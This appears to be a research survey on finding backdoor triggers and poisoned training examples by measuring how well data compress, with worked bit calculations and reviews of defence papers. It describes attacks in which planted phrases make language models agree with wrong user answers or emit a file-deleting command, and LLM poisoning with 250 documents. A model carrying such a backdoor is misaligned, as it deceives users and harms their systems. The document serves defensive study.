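# Detecting backdoor triggers and poisoned subsets in training data through compressibility

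## What a backdoor is and what it means for data to be compressible

A backdoor is a behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model works normally on all other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Attackers usually plant backdoors by poisoning the training data. They add or alter a small number of examples so that the trigger always appears with the output they want, and the model learns to associate the two. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations to 2017. The threat has grown as developers have come to train models on material from strangers, such as web pages and public datasets.

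The poisoned examples all follow one short rule, and the attack depends on it. Data that follow a short rule take fewer bits to write down, so a defender might search the training set for a group of examples that compresses unusually well.

### Backdoor poisoning

The standard image example comes from *BadNets* by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), who used MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They copied some of the training images, brightened a single pixel in the bottom right corner, changed the labels (a marked 1 was labelled 5, for example) and added the copies to the training set. That corner is always dark in the original images, so no clean digit could set off the backdoor. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the trigger failed on at most 0.09% of marked images. In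 a second experiment, the trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, and the network classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The attacker in *BadNets* also runs the training, while much later work assumes a weaker attacker who can change only the data.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a small text example. A language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and changed the answer to agree with the user. The trained model then agrees with the user whenever the phrase appears and otherwise answers as before. The response here follows a rule, but it can also be a fixed text. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion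 Language Models*, describe a coding model in which adding "Please" to a prompt can produce one particular file-deleting command, though that attack also tampers with the training procedure. The closest counterpart to the bright pixel would be a rare phrase always followed by the same reply.

The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has poisoned:

α = |D_poisoned| / (|D_poisoned| + |D_clean|)

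Experiments on images often use a poisoning rate of 1% or 5%, as Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) do in *SCR*, a paper on finding poisoned images. Some attacks put all their poison into one class, and the poisoned share of that class is then more informative. With ten classes of equal size, 0.5% of the whole dataset is 5% of the target class. For large language models, the number of poisoned documents may matter more than the rate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and found that 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens (the word fragments a language model processes).

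The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. For classification, Guo and colleagues exclude test images that already belong to the target class, since a model without a backdoor would give them that label too. A useful attack must also preserve accuracy on clean inputs, or the model's owner will notice.

Attacks differ in what they do to labels. A dirty-label attack, like the one on MNIST, puts the trigger on examples from any class and mislabels them as the attacker's target class. A clean-label attack puts the trigger only on examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels alone. The model can still learn to associate the trigger with the class, particularly if the attacker also distorts the images to make their natural features less useful. Clean-label attacks are harder to spot by eye but succeed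 less often, according to *NT-ML* (2025), another defence paper. The experiments of Yang and colleagues are consistent with this. They wanted only attacks with a success rate above 80%, and three of the four clean-label attacks fell short on their two harder datasets.

A defender's options depend on what they have access to. Someone who trains a model on outside data has every training example and controls the training run, but does not know whether an attack took place or what the trigger is. Some methods need only this access, including the one in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026). Yang and colleagues also require a few trusted clean images, 30 per class by default, and *SAGE* (2026) also requires a small set of examples verified as clean or poisoned. Other defenders start with a finished model. The defender in Wang and colleagues has the model and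 perhaps some clean samples but no training data, and the auditor in Khilar has the weights, the original model and a handful of harmless variants of it. Only defenders who have the training data can compress it, which rules out most people who use a downloaded model.

The assumption that the defender has trusted clean data deserves scrutiny. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how researchers evaluate defences, gives the defender a clean holdout set in every threat model it describes. Such a set is fairly easy to obtain for a ten-class image dataset, but it is less obvious who would certify a sample of text from the open web as clean.

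### Description length

The description length of data is the number of bits it takes to write them down exactly under a given code. An outcome of probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A fair coin toss therefore takes 1 bit, and one of ten equally likely digits takes about 3.32. A label to which a classifier assigns probability 0.99 takes about 0.0145 bits, while one assigned probability 0.001 takes almost 10.

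For a reader to know where each codeword ends, the codeword lengths ℓ must satisfy Σ 2^(−ℓ) ≤ 1. This limits how many codewords can be short, so the average length is lowest when the short ones are kept for likely outcomes. A dataset's description length therefore depends on the code, and every code amounts to a guess about which data are likely.

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of data x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. By the invariance theorem, which Zenil (2020) sets out in *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity*, switching between suitable programming languages changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x. That constant can easily exceed a saving of twenty bits, so K can't be used to judge small differences.

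Another drawback of K is that it cannot be computed in general. The length of any program that prints the data is an upper bound on K, and searching for shorter programs can lower that bound. But proving that the bound equals K would require knowing what every shorter program outputs. Some of those programs may run forever, and no general method can distinguish them from programs that are merely slow.

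The gap between the bound and the true complexity can be enormous. *Kolmogorov's Last Discovery?* (Semenov, Shen and Vereshchagin, 2023) gives a short proof. For any computable time limit and any length n, there is an n-bit string that no program shorter than n bits prints within the limit, because there are fewer such programs than strings. The first such string in dictionary order is therefore incompressible within the limit. But a slower program can find it by trying all the shorter programs, and the only input it needs is n, which takes about log n bits. So a defender who finds nothing to compress learns only that no short description is within reach of the search.

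In practice people work with codes they can compute, and two constructions matter most here. The two-part code first states a model or rule H and then the data D with its help:

L(H) + L(D|H)

Suppose someone tosses a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 333 tails. Writing out the sequence directly takes 1,000 bits. A two-part description first gives the number of tails, in about 10 bits, and then identifies the sequence among all those with 333 tails, in about 913, for a total of 923. Semenov and colleagues use a coin like this to show that the model described in the first part, H, can be too general or too specific. If H is "any sequence of 1,000 tosses", it takes almost no bits to describe, but the second part still needs all 1,000. If H is the sequence itself, the second part is empty, but H includes every random detail of the data. A good H is short and also keeps the second part short.

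If the data contains a backdoor, H might be an ordinary digit classifier plus the rule "if the corner pixel is bright, the label is 5". Adding the rule increases L(H) once but reduces L(D|H) for every poisoned label it explains. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common score in statistics, approximates this kind of two-part length.

The prequential code does without a separate description of the model. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained model and the same images. The sender transmits the labels one at a time, both sides train on each label after it arrives, and each new label costs whatever the current model makes it cost:

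Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier examples)

The overhead of learning now falls on the early labels, which take more bits to encode because the model still predicts badly. For the coin, predicting each toss by Laplace's rule (adding one to the count of heads and one to the count of tails, then taking the proportions) gives exactly the same total as the other code, 923 bits, whatever the order of the tosses. For a neural network, the total depends on the order of the data and the details of training.

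In poisoned MNIST, the first marked 1 with the label 5 takes many bits to encode because the model gives that label a low probability. After enough such examples, the model predicts the 5, and the remaining labels of this kind take almost no bits. The sum covers only the labels. The sender and receiver already have the images, so a bright pixel that repeats a thousand times saves bits only if it helps predict a label. Clean-label attacks should therefore be harder to find with such a code, because their labels are correct and a good classifier can encode them in few bits without learning the trigger.

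### Compressors as stand-ins

The quickest way to get an upper bound on K is to run zip. The compressed file and the unpacking program together reproduce the data, so their combined length is a valid bound. *Normalized Compression Distance of Multisets with Applications* (Cohen and Vitányi, 2013) uses real compressors in this way. How tight the bound is depends on the data. Compressors like zip exploit repeated strings and uneven frequencies, and some image formats also exploit the similarity between neighbouring pixels. Using one of these compressors to approximate K assumes that the regularities in natural data are mostly of these kinds.

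Some evidence suggests that the choice of compressor is not critical. Aczel, Vettor and colleagues (2025), in *The Unwinnable Arms Race of AI Image Detection*, scaled 19 image datasets to 32 by 32 pixels, joined each into a single PNG file and divided the compressed size by the original size. The ratio was 0.163 for MNIST and 0.701 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Four other compressors (zip, bzip2, zstd and NumPy's npz format) gave similar rankings, with rank correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95.

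This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five tools detect similar patterns. Zenil objects that popular compressors detect only statistical repetition, so they measure something closer to Shannon entropy, the average code length in bits under a probability distribution, than to Kolmogorov complexity. He gives the example of π, whose digits can be printed indefinitely by a short program but look random, so zip detects no pattern in them. Zenil has an interest in this criticism because he promotes his own estimators, but the example is correct.

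The ranking applies to whole datasets, but a defender needs to find a few poisoned examples inside one. The usual zip method searches for repeats only within the previous 32 kilobytes, which is about ten uncompressed CIFAR-10 images. At a poisoning rate of 1%, poisoned images are a hundred images apart on average, so one trigger is usually outside that window by the time zip reaches the next.

### What "compression" refers to

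The backdoor literature also uses "compression" in other senses. Some defences compress or denoise the inputs, for instance by saving every image as a low-quality JPEG, to try to remove the trigger before the image reaches the model. Others compress the trained model, or use techniques designed for that purpose. Pruning, for example, removes neurons from a network, usually to make it smaller, but *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) uses it as a defence. Neither kind of defence tests whether the training data have a short description, which is what compressibility means in the rest of this report.

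Anyone who does ask has to settle two things: what is it that has a short description, and short compared with what?

The poisoned documents of Souly and colleagues show that poison can be hard to compress when each document is taken alone. Each consists of a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger, and then 400 to 900 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of about 200,000, because the attack is meant to make the model produce gibberish. A random token from such a vocabulary takes more than 17 bits to encode, and no compressor can do better. Each poisoned document is therefore harder to compress than the clean text around it, and a defender who looked for unusually small zip files would miss all 250. The trigger, which is the same in every poisoned document, and the rule that gibberish follows it can still be described briefly.

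The comparison matters because clean data are full of regularities too. The black margin of an MNIST digit is at least as regular as a bright pixel in the corner. Yang and colleagues deal with the same difficulty, although their method does not count bits. They reconstruct the network's internal features for each training image as a weighted average of the features of clean images from the same class, subtract the result, and check whether the remainders within a class point in a common direction. A large remainder does not by itself show that an image is poisoned, since thirty clean images cannot cover everything a class contains. Clean images can also share a direction, so they flag a class only if its shift is far stronger than in the other classes. This assumes that the attacker targets a single class. Averaged over attacks, the method finds more than 99.5% of the poisoned images and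 wrongly flags fewer than 2% of the clean ones. That is a good result for the field, but if 1% of the images are poisoned, wrongly flagging just 1% of the clean ones means that about half of the flagged images are clean.

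## How many bits a planted trigger saves

An invented dataset gives a rough idea of how many bits a trigger saves. It has 50,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of 5,000. An attacker takes 500 images from classes 1 to 9, pastes the same 3-by-3 patch of coloured pixels into the same corner of each, and changes their labels to class 0. The poisoning rate is 1%. All figures for this dataset are calculated from these assumptions, not measured.

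### When the attacker changes the labels

The defender first needs a code for the labels that doesn't use the patch. Suppose they have a classifier, trained on separate, trusted images, that gives the true class of every image a probability of 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 evenly among the other nine classes. A correct label then takes −log₂ 0.95 ≈ 0.074 bits, and a wrong one takes −log₂(0.05/9) ≈ 7.49 bits. The 500 poisoned labels take about 3,746 bits in total and the 49,500 clean labels about 3,663, so 1% of the images account for about half of the label code.

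Now the defender adds the rule "patch means class 0", which takes some bits to state. The patch has nine pixels with three colour values each, and at 8 bits per value that makes 216 bits. It fits into the image in 30 × 30 = 900 positions, and naming one of them takes about 10 bits. Naming one of ten classes takes about 3. The rule therefore costs about 229 bits. If the new code gives class 0 a probability of 0.99 whenever the patch is present, the 500 poisoned labels now take about 7 bits altogether. The net saving is

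3,746 − 7 − 229 ≈ 3,510 bits

The sender does not have to list the poisoned images, because the receiver already has all the images and can look for the patch.

Each poisoned label saves about 7.48 bits, so the rule saves at least as many bits as it takes to describe once 31 examples are poisoned, or 0.06% of the dataset. A simpler trigger needs fewer examples. Gu and colleagues added a single bright pixel to greyscale digits. Describing its position, its brightness and the target class takes about 21 bits, which three mislabelled examples would save.

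These figures depend on the baseline classifier. The better it predicts the honest labels, the more a planted label stands out and the fewer poisoned examples the rule needs to break even. If the classifier gave the true class a probability of 0.99, each poisoned label would take 9.8 bits to encode and the rule would break even at 24 examples. With a probability of 0.6, the rule would need 52.

These figures also hold only if no clean image contains the patch. That is a reasonable assumption for nine pixels of random colours, but a plain white patch would also match many overexposed photographs. Each matching clean image from another class would add about 9.7 bits, because the rule would predict class 0 for it with great confidence. About 360 such matches would cancel the saving.

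### When the labels are correct

In a clean-label version of the attack, the 500 patched images already belong to class 0. Without the rule, their labels take 0.074 bits each, or 37 bits in total. The rule reduces that to 7 bits, which saves 30, but the rule itself takes 229 bits to encode.

| | Dirty-label attack | Clean-label attack |
|---|---|---|
| 500 labels without the rule | 3,746 bits | 37 bits |
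| 500 labels with the rule | 7 bits | 7 bits |
| Stating the rule | 229 bits | 229 bits |
| Net saving | about 3,510 bits | about −199 bits |

The attacker would have to patch about 3,850 of the 5,000 images in the class for the trigger rule to save as many bits as it takes to state. By this criterion, a defender who encodes only the labels would be right to leave the rule out, and would therefore miss the attack.

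The image distortions that attackers often add in such cases could make the attack detectable again. If the distortion lowered the baseline's probability for the true class to 0.5, each label would take 1 bit to encode, and the rule would save about 490 bits before subtracting the bits needed to encode the rule itself. The rule gives a net saving once that probability falls below about 0.72. The distortion may not lower the probability that far, though, particularly if the defender's baseline differs a lot from the network the attacker had in mind.

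The patch can also save bits in the images themselves. Aczel and colleagues measured a PNG compression ratio of 0.701 on CIFAR-10, or about 5.6 bits per colour value. If a lossless image code encodes the patch at that rate, its 27 values take about 151 bits, and 500 copies take about 75,600. A code that describes the patch once, in 226 bits, can leave out the copies. But this time the receiver does not have the images, so the code must also mark which of them carry the patch. Since 1% do, a yes-or-no flag takes about 0.081 bits per image on average, or 4,040 bits for all 50,000. The net saving is about 71,300 bits, and any image code that takes more than about 0.32 bits per value would give some saving.

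This saving is twenty times the saving in the labels and does not depend on whether the labels are correct, but it is much less distinctive. The full image code would be about 860 million bits, so the trigger's saving is less than 0.01% of it, compared with nearly half of the label code in the dirty-label case. Natural repetition also saves far more. One accidental duplicate of a photograph saves about 17,200 bits, so five duplicates save more than the trigger does.

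If the defender sends the labels before the images, only the 5,000 images in class 0 need flags, because the clean-label attack patches no other class. The flags then take 2,345 bits instead of 4,040. The saving of about 1,700 bits comes from the link between patch and class. That link barely shortened the label code, because the rest of each image was already enough to predict the class. A natural feature linked to a class, such as wheels in pictures of lorries, would produce the same kind of saving.

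### Turning a saving into a test

A saving of 3,510 bits sounds large, but a defender needs to know how often a saving of that size would come about by chance. A simple inequality gives an upper limit. Let P₀ be the null model, meaning the probability distribution that describes the data if nothing unusual is going on, and let L be the codeword lengths of any other code. Both must be fixed in advance. The probability under P₀ that the other code saves at least k bits is then at most 2^(−k):

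P₀( L(x) ≤ −log₂ P₀(x) − k ) ≤ 2^(−k)

The proof sums a bound over all data x on which the other code saves at least k bits. For each such x, P₀(x) ≤ 2^(−k) × 2^(−L(x)). The terms 2^(−L(x)) sum to at most 1, as they must for any decodable set of codewords, so the total probability of such data is at most 2^(−k).

*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* (Grünwald, 2004) gives the simplest case, in which the data are tosses of a fair coin and the probability of compressing them by more than 20 bits is less than one in a million. *Large-scale network motif analysis using compression* (2017) calls this result the "no-hypercompression inequality" and uses it to look for small patterns that recur unusually often in networks. A related paper, *A tutorial on MDL hypothesis testing for graph analysis* (2018), applies it to a clique, a group of nodes that are all connected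 to one another. If describing the clique first lets the rest of the graph be described in few enough bits, the graph is very unlikely to have come from the null model. The code that mentions cliques must be chosen before anyone looks at the data, but it doesn't have to be a good model of graphs in general.

Despite that condition, a defender can search the data for a trigger by using a two-part code. They fix a language of rules in advance, here "this 3-by-3 patch in this position means this class", and each rule takes about 229 bits to state. They can then search all of the roughly 2^229 rules and report the best one, because counting the bits needed to state it already corrects for the size of the search. If they also wanted to try other patch sizes, say every rectangle up to five pixels on a side, they would need about 5 more bits to state the size.

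In the dirty-label example, a net saving of 3,510 bits has a probability of at most 2^(−3,510) under the null model. This is strong evidence that the labels did not come from the baseline's probabilities, but it is not evidence of an attacker, because the null model is a claim about every label in the dataset and can fail for ordinary reasons.

Suppose the dataset has no trigger, and the baseline is right 97% of the time but always assigns 95% confidence to its predictions. A second code that uses 97% instead saves about 350 bits across the 50,000 labels. The inequality then rejects the null model at 2^(−350), even though the baseline is only slightly underconfident. The network-motif paper partly addresses this kind of problem by comparing the alternative code with a lower bound on the code length for a whole set of null models, so that the result does not depend on one arbitrary choice.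 A defender could similarly adjust the baseline's confidence before comparing the codes.

A natural regularity is harder to deal with because it can save as many bits as a planted trigger, and the code lengths then don't distinguish the two. Suppose 500 of the photographs came from one toy shop and have its logo in the corner. They show toy cars and toy horses, which the baseline puts in the classes for cars and horses, but the people who labelled the dataset put every toy in class 0. The rule "logo means class 0" then saves as many bits as the planted patch. The trained network may also respond to the logo as it does to the patch, which would make the logo a natural trigger.

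The defender therefore wants a baseline that already accounts for such regularities. If the baseline's training data had included the shop's pictures, it would give those labels a high probability and the logo rule would save almost nothing. Any rule that still saved many bits would describe something absent from the trusted data, which could be a trigger or just a new supplier. The baseline's learning from the suspect data must also be restricted. Otherwise it would learn the backdoor and predict the poisoned labels too, and stating the trigger rule separately would save nothing.

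*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that, under realistic assumptions, no backdoor detector can work universally without some information about the attacker. It also criticises earlier evaluations that used only backdoored models and never reported the false-alarm rate on clean ones. The same criticism would apply to a compression test tried only on poisoned datasets.

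### Measuring savings with a neural network

So far the baseline has been a fixed table of probabilities, and the rule has been written by hand. Real triggers may be blurred, faint or spread over the whole image, in which case no short formula describes them in terms of pixels. A neural network may still learn them, and its predictions can serve as the code.

The prequential code does this in principle, but it calls for retraining the network after every label. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used a cheaper version that works in blocks. The sender transmits a whole block of labels with the current model, both sides then train a new model on everything sent so far, and that model encodes the next block:

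Σ over blocks s, Σ over labels i in block s, −log₂ p_(s−1)(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p_(s−1) is the model trained on the blocks before s. The total is an upper bound on the description length, and it can be small. Blier and Ollivier encoded the 60,000 MNIST training labels in 4,100 bits, about 2% of what they would take if all ten digits were equally likely. That is roughly 0.07 bits per label, including the bits used while the model was learning to read digits from scratch. Another established method, which encodes the network's weights approximately, needed six times as many bits.

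Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *Rissanen Data Analysis*, turned this into a way of asking what a dataset contains. They named the method after Jorma Rissanen, who introduced the minimum description length principle. They compute the code length of the labels twice, once with some feature of the input available and once without it. If the labels are shorter with the feature, it is useful for predicting them:

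L(labels | inputs, feature) < L(labels | inputs)

They used nine blocks. The first had 64 labels, encoded as if every class were equally likely, and the total number of labels sent grew by a constant factor with each block. They averaged each measurement over five random seeds. To rely less on any one kind of network, they trained ten models for most of their text datasets and used whichever gave the shortest code for the next block. Encoding that choice adds only log₂ 10 bits for each block after the first, about 27 bits in total.

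In one experiment, Perez and colleagues measured how much word order helps compress the labels in MNLI, a dataset in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Some earlier work had claimed that trained language models barely use word order on such tasks, since their answers change little when the words are shuffled. Perez and colleagues measured the code length of the labels for up to 10,000 examples. The labels took about 75% of the bits they would take from the label frequencies alone when the words were shuffled, and about 50% when the words were in order. If the three answers are about equally common, word order saves about 0.4 bits per label, or some 4,000 bits over 10,000 examples.

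The method can also detect natural shortcuts, which nobody planted, and it would treat a planted one the same way. In SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, words referring to men helped compress the labels more than words referring to women, although the words referring to women were more frequent. In four other datasets, text length alone made the labels slightly easier to compress.

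Perez and colleagues did not try their method on poisoned data. On the invented dataset, it might send the labels in nine blocks, with running totals of 64, 147, 338, 778, 1,789, 4,113, 9,457, 21,745 and 50,000. If the order is random and 1% of the images are poisoned, the model that encodes the sixth block has trained on about 18 poisoned examples, and the one that encodes the seventh has trained on about 41. If the network needs 31 poisoned examples to learn the trigger, the first 41 poisoned labels take about 7.5 bits each, or 308 bits in total, and the others take almost none. Sending the labels in blocks wastes some bits, because the network could have learned the trigger ten poisoned labels earlier.

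Next the defender covers that corner in every image and measures again. With the trigger hidden, all 500 poisoned labels take many bits to encode, so the total rises by about 3,400 bits. If the network needed 100 examples instead of 31 to learn the trigger, it would learn it only in time for the last block. The first 217 poisoned labels would then take many bits even with the corner visible, so covering it would add only about 2,100 bits. Both estimates assume the network is as accurate as the baseline from the start. A real network's predictions are much less confident in the early blocks, so the poisoned labels there would take fewer bits than estimated.

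The defender has to know which corner to cover. Searching every 3-by-3 window would take 900 measurements, each with eight training runs (the first block needs none). That is 7,200 runs for one random seed and 36,000 for five. Covering larger areas would require fewer runs but also hide more of the objects in the photographs, making the correct labels harder to predict. A trigger spread thinly across the whole image would survive any small cover. Rissanen Data Analysis is therefore a good way to check a suspected trigger, but using it to find an unknown one takes a lot of compute.

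### When a network learns the rule

The invented calculation assumes that a network learns the trigger at about the point where the rule starts to save bits. Real networks are not built to minimise description length, so this needs evidence. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, tested a closely related prediction about shortcuts. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to prefer simple features, such as a background colour, over complicated ones, such as the shape of an animal. They propose that a network behaves roughly like someone looking for the shortest two-part description, whose expected length for a model p and N training examples is

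L(p) + N × (average bits per label under p)

The first term is fixed, while the second grows with the number of examples, N. When N is small, a feature with a small first term gives the lower total even if it predicts the label poorly. As N grows, a better predictor eventually saves enough on the second term to make up for its larger first term, and the network should switch to it.

To test this, they built images of handwritten digits in which the task was to decide whether the digit was at least 5. In one setting, the colour of the digit gave the right answer 75% of the time and its shape gave it every time. A label predicted from colour takes about 0.81 bits on average, and one predicted perfectly from shape takes none. If shape took 1,000 bits more to learn than colour, the switch would come at about 1,230 examples. (The 1,000 is only for illustration.)

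In another setting, they flipped 15% of the labels, so shape was no longer fully reliable. They also put a small pattern of 32 black or white pixels along the right edge of every image, drawn from one of two banks of 50 patterns. The bank determined which colour went with which label, so the pattern and colour together gave the label exactly. Using them is more accurate than using shape, but the network first has to memorise 100 arbitrary patterns. As predicted, the network relied on shape at medium dataset sizes and on the patterns at large ones, and with larger banks it switched at larger dataset sizes. Across all the configurations, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

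The agreement is impressive, but the two quantities compared are not independent. Marty and colleagues estimated the fixed number of bits needed to describe each feature by training networks on data where only that feature was informative and measuring how many excess bits they needed before they had learned it. A feature therefore counts as simple if the network learns it from few examples, and the experiment shows that how quickly networks learn features separately predicts which one they rely on when more than one is informative. They worked only with small fully connected networks and simple images, because each estimate requires so many training runs.

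The edge patterns look rather like triggers, but they differ from a backdoor because they appear in every image and compete with shape for the same labels. A backdoor trigger appears in a few images and usually leaves the others unchanged, so the network can learn both the trigger and the ordinary features. Marty and colleagues did not test that situation.

If their account does carry over, the trigger rule in the invented dataset should become worth learning at about 3,060 images when the poisoning rate is 1%, because it saves an average of about 0.075 bits per training example. At 0.1%, it would take ten times as many images. The number of poisoned images is 31 in both cases, which fits the finding of Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned documents was enough at every model size they tried. The account does not explain why their number was somewhere between 100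 and 250.

An attacker might also try to avoid detection by using several patches. With 18 different patches shared among the 500 images, describing them all would take about 3,900 bits, more than could be saved on the labels, so the defender's test would find nothing. But a network that learned only what shortened the description would not learn these patches as triggers either. The attacker gains only if the network can describe them in fewer bits than the defender can, for instance because all 18 are unusually bright and the network has learned to respond to brightness. This seems quite likely in practice, since a pixel-by-pixel description is crude.

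*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) also gives evidence that networks do not always switch when they should. It joined each image of a 0 to a photograph of a car and each image of a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Networks trained on the pairs used only the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs did not change their predictions, although one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy from the photographs alone. Description length can account for this, because the digits already predict the label perfectly and using the photographs as well would save no bits.

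Another of their experiments fits the description-length account less well. They made artificial data in which a simple feature was right 95% of the time and several more complicated features were right every time. Networks trained on the complicated features alone reached 100% accuracy, so there was enough data to learn them. When the simple feature was also present, the networks relied only on it and stayed at about 95%. A learner that minimised total description length should have switched to the complicated features once there were enough examples. The result is mildly encouraging for a defender, because it suggests that networks may favour simple triggers even more strongly than the bit counts imply. But Shah and colleagues studied natural features too, and mention backdoors only as related work.

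### How much the network has absorbed

One might hope to skip the search for candidate features and look at a single number for the whole training run. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define such a number in order to distinguish training that teaches a language model something new from training that brings out what it could already do. The excess description length is the prequential code length of the n training labels minus what n new labels would take under the finished model:

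EDL = Σᵢ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, earlier examples) − n × (average test loss in bits)

The excess measures the loss that disappears as the model learns. If the labels are random, the loss is about the same at the end as at the beginning, so the excess is close to zero however long the training lasts. A value clearly above zero means the data contain something learnable. This is a useful check on a measurement, but it cannot separate a poisoned dataset from a clean one, because any dataset worth training on contains something learnable.

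A backdoor would also have very little effect on the test loss or the excess description length. Donoway and colleagues analyse a rule that applies only to a fraction π of the data and saves Δ bits per example there. Learning it lowers the average test loss by about π × Δ. For the planted patch, the reduction is 0.01 × 7.48, or 0.075 bits per example, if 1% of the test images contain the trigger, and zero on a clean test set. The backdoor's contribution to the excess description length is the number of bits needed to encode the poisoned labels before the network has learned the trigger. With 31 labels at about 7.5 bits each, that is roughly 230 bits, the same number needed to state the rule. For comparison, the whole label code for MNIST, a much easier problem than ten classes of photographs, was 4,100 bits.

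The excess description length is small because the trigger is simple. It measures how much information the network needed to learn the rule, whereas the 3,510 bits in the first calculation measure how much the rule helps once the network has learned it. A network learns a short rule from few examples, so some defenders look for poison among the examples that a network learns first.

Donoway and colleagues support these points with simplified mathematical models and do not consider poisoned data. They stress that the number depends on the training procedure, so a defender would have to train on two datasets in the same way to compare them.

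A similar quantity needs no test set. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the code length of the training labels under the finished model from their prequential code length, and calls the difference the prequential regret. It shows that, for networks that fit their training data almost perfectly, the expected regret is an upper limit on the description length of the trained network. On CIFAR-10 and the similar but finer-grained CIFAR-100, the regret had a correlation of more than 0.9 with the error on new data. Neither dataset had a planted trigger. The patch would again add only about 230 bits, which could easily be less than the variation between random seeds. To find it, a defender would have to split up the total and check which examples' code lengths fall together.

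## Choosing the poisoned subset by total description length

In *BIC-based Mixture Model Defense against Data Poisoning Attacks on Classifiers*, Li, Miller and colleagues split the total description length by sorting the training examples into groups and counting the bits for each group. They use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) to look for the grouping that gives the whole training set the shortest description, then discard the examples that fit a group from another class better than any group from their own. The defender needs no trusted data and does not have to know which classes the attacker chose. This is close to a literal description-length test, but it was designed to find mislabelled examples, and a footnote in the paper excludes backdoors.

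### What a group costs

A mixture model treats data as coming from several groups, called components, each with its own probability distribution. Photographs labelled "ship", for instance, might fall into one component of white ships at sea and another of grey ships in harbour. The probability of an example x is

P(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ P(x; Λⱼ)

where αⱼ is the share of component j and Λⱼ stands for its parameters. Li and colleagues fit a separate mixture to each class. For images, a component is a bell curve with a mean and a variance for every feature. For text, it is a list of word probabilities.

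Adding components improves the fit but also adds parameters. To balance the two, Li and colleagues assign each example to the component that gives it the highest probability and minimise

BIC = Σ over components j, ½ |Λⱼ| log₂ T − Σ over examples i, log₂ P(xᵢ; its component)

Here |Λⱼ| is the number of parameters in component j and T is the number of training examples. The first sum is the L(H) of a two-part code and the second is L(D|H). (They also charge a bit or two per component for recording what the method did to it.)

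Each component adds many bits to the description. With 20,000 images and 512 features, a component has 1,024 parameters at about 7.1 bits each, or about 7,300 bits in total. For emails with a vocabulary of 30,000 words, a full list of word probabilities would take more than 200,000 bits. Minimizing the BIC would then give far too few components, so Li and colleagues let text components share many of their parameters.

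### How the method removes examples

1. For each class, the method fits mixtures with 1 to 25 components and keeps the number with the lowest BIC. If 25 is best, it tries more.
2. It then tries two changes to every component. It can remove the component, which saves the bits for its parameters, and move each of its examples to the best-fitting component elsewhere, in any class. Or it can revise the component, moving only the examples that another class fits better and re-estimating the parameters from the rest.
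3. It makes the one change that lowers the total BIC most, and returns to step 2.
4. When no change lowers the total any further, it deletes every example that has ended up in a class other than the one on its label. The defender trains the classifier on what is left.

Suppose an attacker has labelled 800 photographs of cars as ships. The mixture for cars already describes these photographs well, so moving them there lowers the BIC's fit term. The mixture for ships may then need one fewer component, which lowers the complexity term. The search never restores a component it has removed, so it can stop at a grouping that is only locally optimal, although an example can still move back to its own class at a later step.

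### Results on mislabelled data

Li and colleagues tested the method on two text datasets and three image datasets. They added genuine examples with wrong labels to the training set. In TREC05, a collection of emails, they added mislabelled examples either to the spam class alone or to both spam and legitimate mail. In the other datasets they used five classes and drew the mislabelled examples from between one and five of them. The table shows the results when the mislabelled examples came from all five classes, and for TREC05 when 6,000 legitimate emails were labelled as spam. The SVM (support vector machine) is a simple linear classifier here, and the ResNets are image networks.

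| Dataset and classifier | Poisoning rate | Accuracy with clean data | Accuracy with poisoned data | Accuracy after cleaning | Poisoned examples found | Clean examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC05, SVM | 26% | 95.2% | 75.0% | 93.3% | 88.7% | 6.5% |
| 20 Newsgroups, SVM | 21% | 91.7% | 52.8% | 87.4% | 77.6% | 1.6% |
| MNIST, ResNet-18 | 29% | 99.8% | 82.7% | 98.7% | 93.2% | 5.3% |
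| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 17% | 86.3% | 74.3% | 84.2% | 92.9% | 16.3% |
| STL-10, ResNet-34 | 17% | 90.3% | 81.7% | 89.0% | 80.4% | 0.3% |

The cleaning restores most of the lost accuracy in every row, but it is less precise at identifying which examples are poisoned. On CIFAR-10, the method removed about 3,250 clean images along with 3,700 poisoned ones. This did the classifier little harm, but anyone inspecting the removed images to study the attack would find that almost half were clean. The method also does worse with many classes. On CIFAR-100, with all 100 classes attacked, it raised accuracy only from 46.9% to 48.6%, compared with about 56% for clean data.

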